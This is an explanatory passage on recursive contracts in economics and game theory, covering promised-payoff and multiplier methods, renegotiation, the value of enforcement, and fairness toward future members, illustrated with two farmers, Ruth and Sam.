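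With a discount factor of 0.8, for instance, a contract might favour Ruth heavily at first. It would have to raise Sam's share to about 4.88 of every 10 units by his first good harvest, and could then leave the shares unchanged for ever.

The planner can instead record the payoff it has promised each person, like the target vectors used for planning with whole sets. Marcet and Marimon prefer multipliers because multipliers start at zero, whereas the planner must solve the problem to find the right initial promises. But weights don't always identify a promise. In the opening example, (3, 3) and (0, 6) have the same score under equal weights, so the planner cannot tell from the weights whether it has promised Ruth an expected payoff of 1 or 3.

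*Recursive Contracts, Lotteries and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets* (Cole and Kubler, 2011) deals with such ties by holding a lottery between the tied options and adding its result to the state. Marimon and Werner (2021) extend the theory to problems where binding constraints or multiple solutions create kinks in the value function.

### Binding agreements and renegotiation

Most of these methods would be unnecessary if agreements were binding, but Zaccour (2007), in *Time Consistency in Cooperative Differential Games*, considers that assumption unrealistic. Rational parties have no reason to keep an agreement if they can do better by abandoning it, whatever they announced earlier, and the number of court disputes suggests that many do abandon their agreements. Parilina, Reddy and Zaccour mention Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol on climate change as an example.

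The value of enforcement depends on the case. Without a court, the farmers' contract gives the same long-run utility as eating 4.97 units every year. A court would raise this to 5, and farming alone would lower it to 4.31. The contract therefore achieves about 96% of the gain over farming alone that full enforcement would bring, so an expensive court would not be worth paying for. In the opening example without transfers or deposits, enforcement raises the product from 21 to 24.

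All these contracts still depend on a commitment that leaving will have lasting consequences. Marín-Solano points out that a threat to end cooperation for ever is credible only if the parties cannot negotiate again after a breakdown. If they can, refusing to agree only interrupts cooperation for a short period. Bargaining under this weaker threat produces a plan that the parties will follow, but it may leave somebody worse off than if cooperation had never been possible.

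Renegotiation can also undo a repair. In the opening example, a transfer of 1 keeps Ruth in the agreement because leaving is worth 1 to her. If she and Sam could start new talks as soon as she left, they might settle on (3, 3). She would then have no reason to accept less than 3. A transfer of 3 produces totals of (7, 3), the same as with no transfers.

Real disputes often combine both threats. Marcusse (2017) models wages that employers and workers can renegotiate at any time, and finds that the wage splits a mixture of two gains, one from working together for the next moment and the other from the whole employment relationship. The mixture depends on whether a dispute is more likely to cause a delay or end the relationship.

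Parties have a stronger reason to reopen an agreement when they learn something they could not have planned for. Petrosian studies players who know the rules and payoffs only for a limited time ahead. They bargain over the period they can see, follow that agreement until new information arrives, and then bargain again. A payment schedule within each period keeps each player's share consistent with the principle they chose, and the payments add up to what the group earns.

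This handles new information well, but it can neglect promises whose rewards come after the visible period. If Ruth and Sam can see only one step ahead, Sam has no assurance that sacrificing at the first step will earn him 6 units at the second. They could agree in advance that new talks must take past sacrifices into account, for example by carrying over the accumulated rewards or the current weights.

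Bad luck that the parties foresaw is a poor reason to reopen a bargain. The farmers know that harvests vary, and if either could demand new terms after each harvest, they could not insure each other. A new plant disease that their contract doesn't mention is a better reason. If any change required both farmers' consent, they could respond to the disease while protecting the insurance, but either could block a reasonable change.

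Participation constraints can also conflict with fairness, because they raise the weight of people with good alternatives, who may already be better off. In the farmers' contract, the person with the good harvest gets the larger share. If Ruth's opportunity outside the opening agreement were worth 3 instead of 1, Sam would have to give her 3 of his 6 units, although she already had 4 and he had none. Someone with no alternative would never receive a higher weight this way, however little they had.

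People who are absent when an agreement is made cannot bargain over it. *Efficiency and Lack of Commitment in an Overlapping Generations Model* studies an economy where a young person and an old person can share their resources at each date, but the young cannot commit to what they will give when they are old. An old person who expects no later benefit has no selfish reason to help the next generation after a bad year, even if both generations would have agreed to such help before either was born.

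The original parties can give future members a weight, but the contract must keep the current members willing to stay. Suppose Ruth and Sam agree to save part of each harvest in a shared barn for Tara, who will join them in ten years. If they both agree to eat the food in year nine, neither of them loses anything, and Tara cannot object. Requiring the consent of everyone present does not protect her, so somebody outside the agreement would have to guard the barn.
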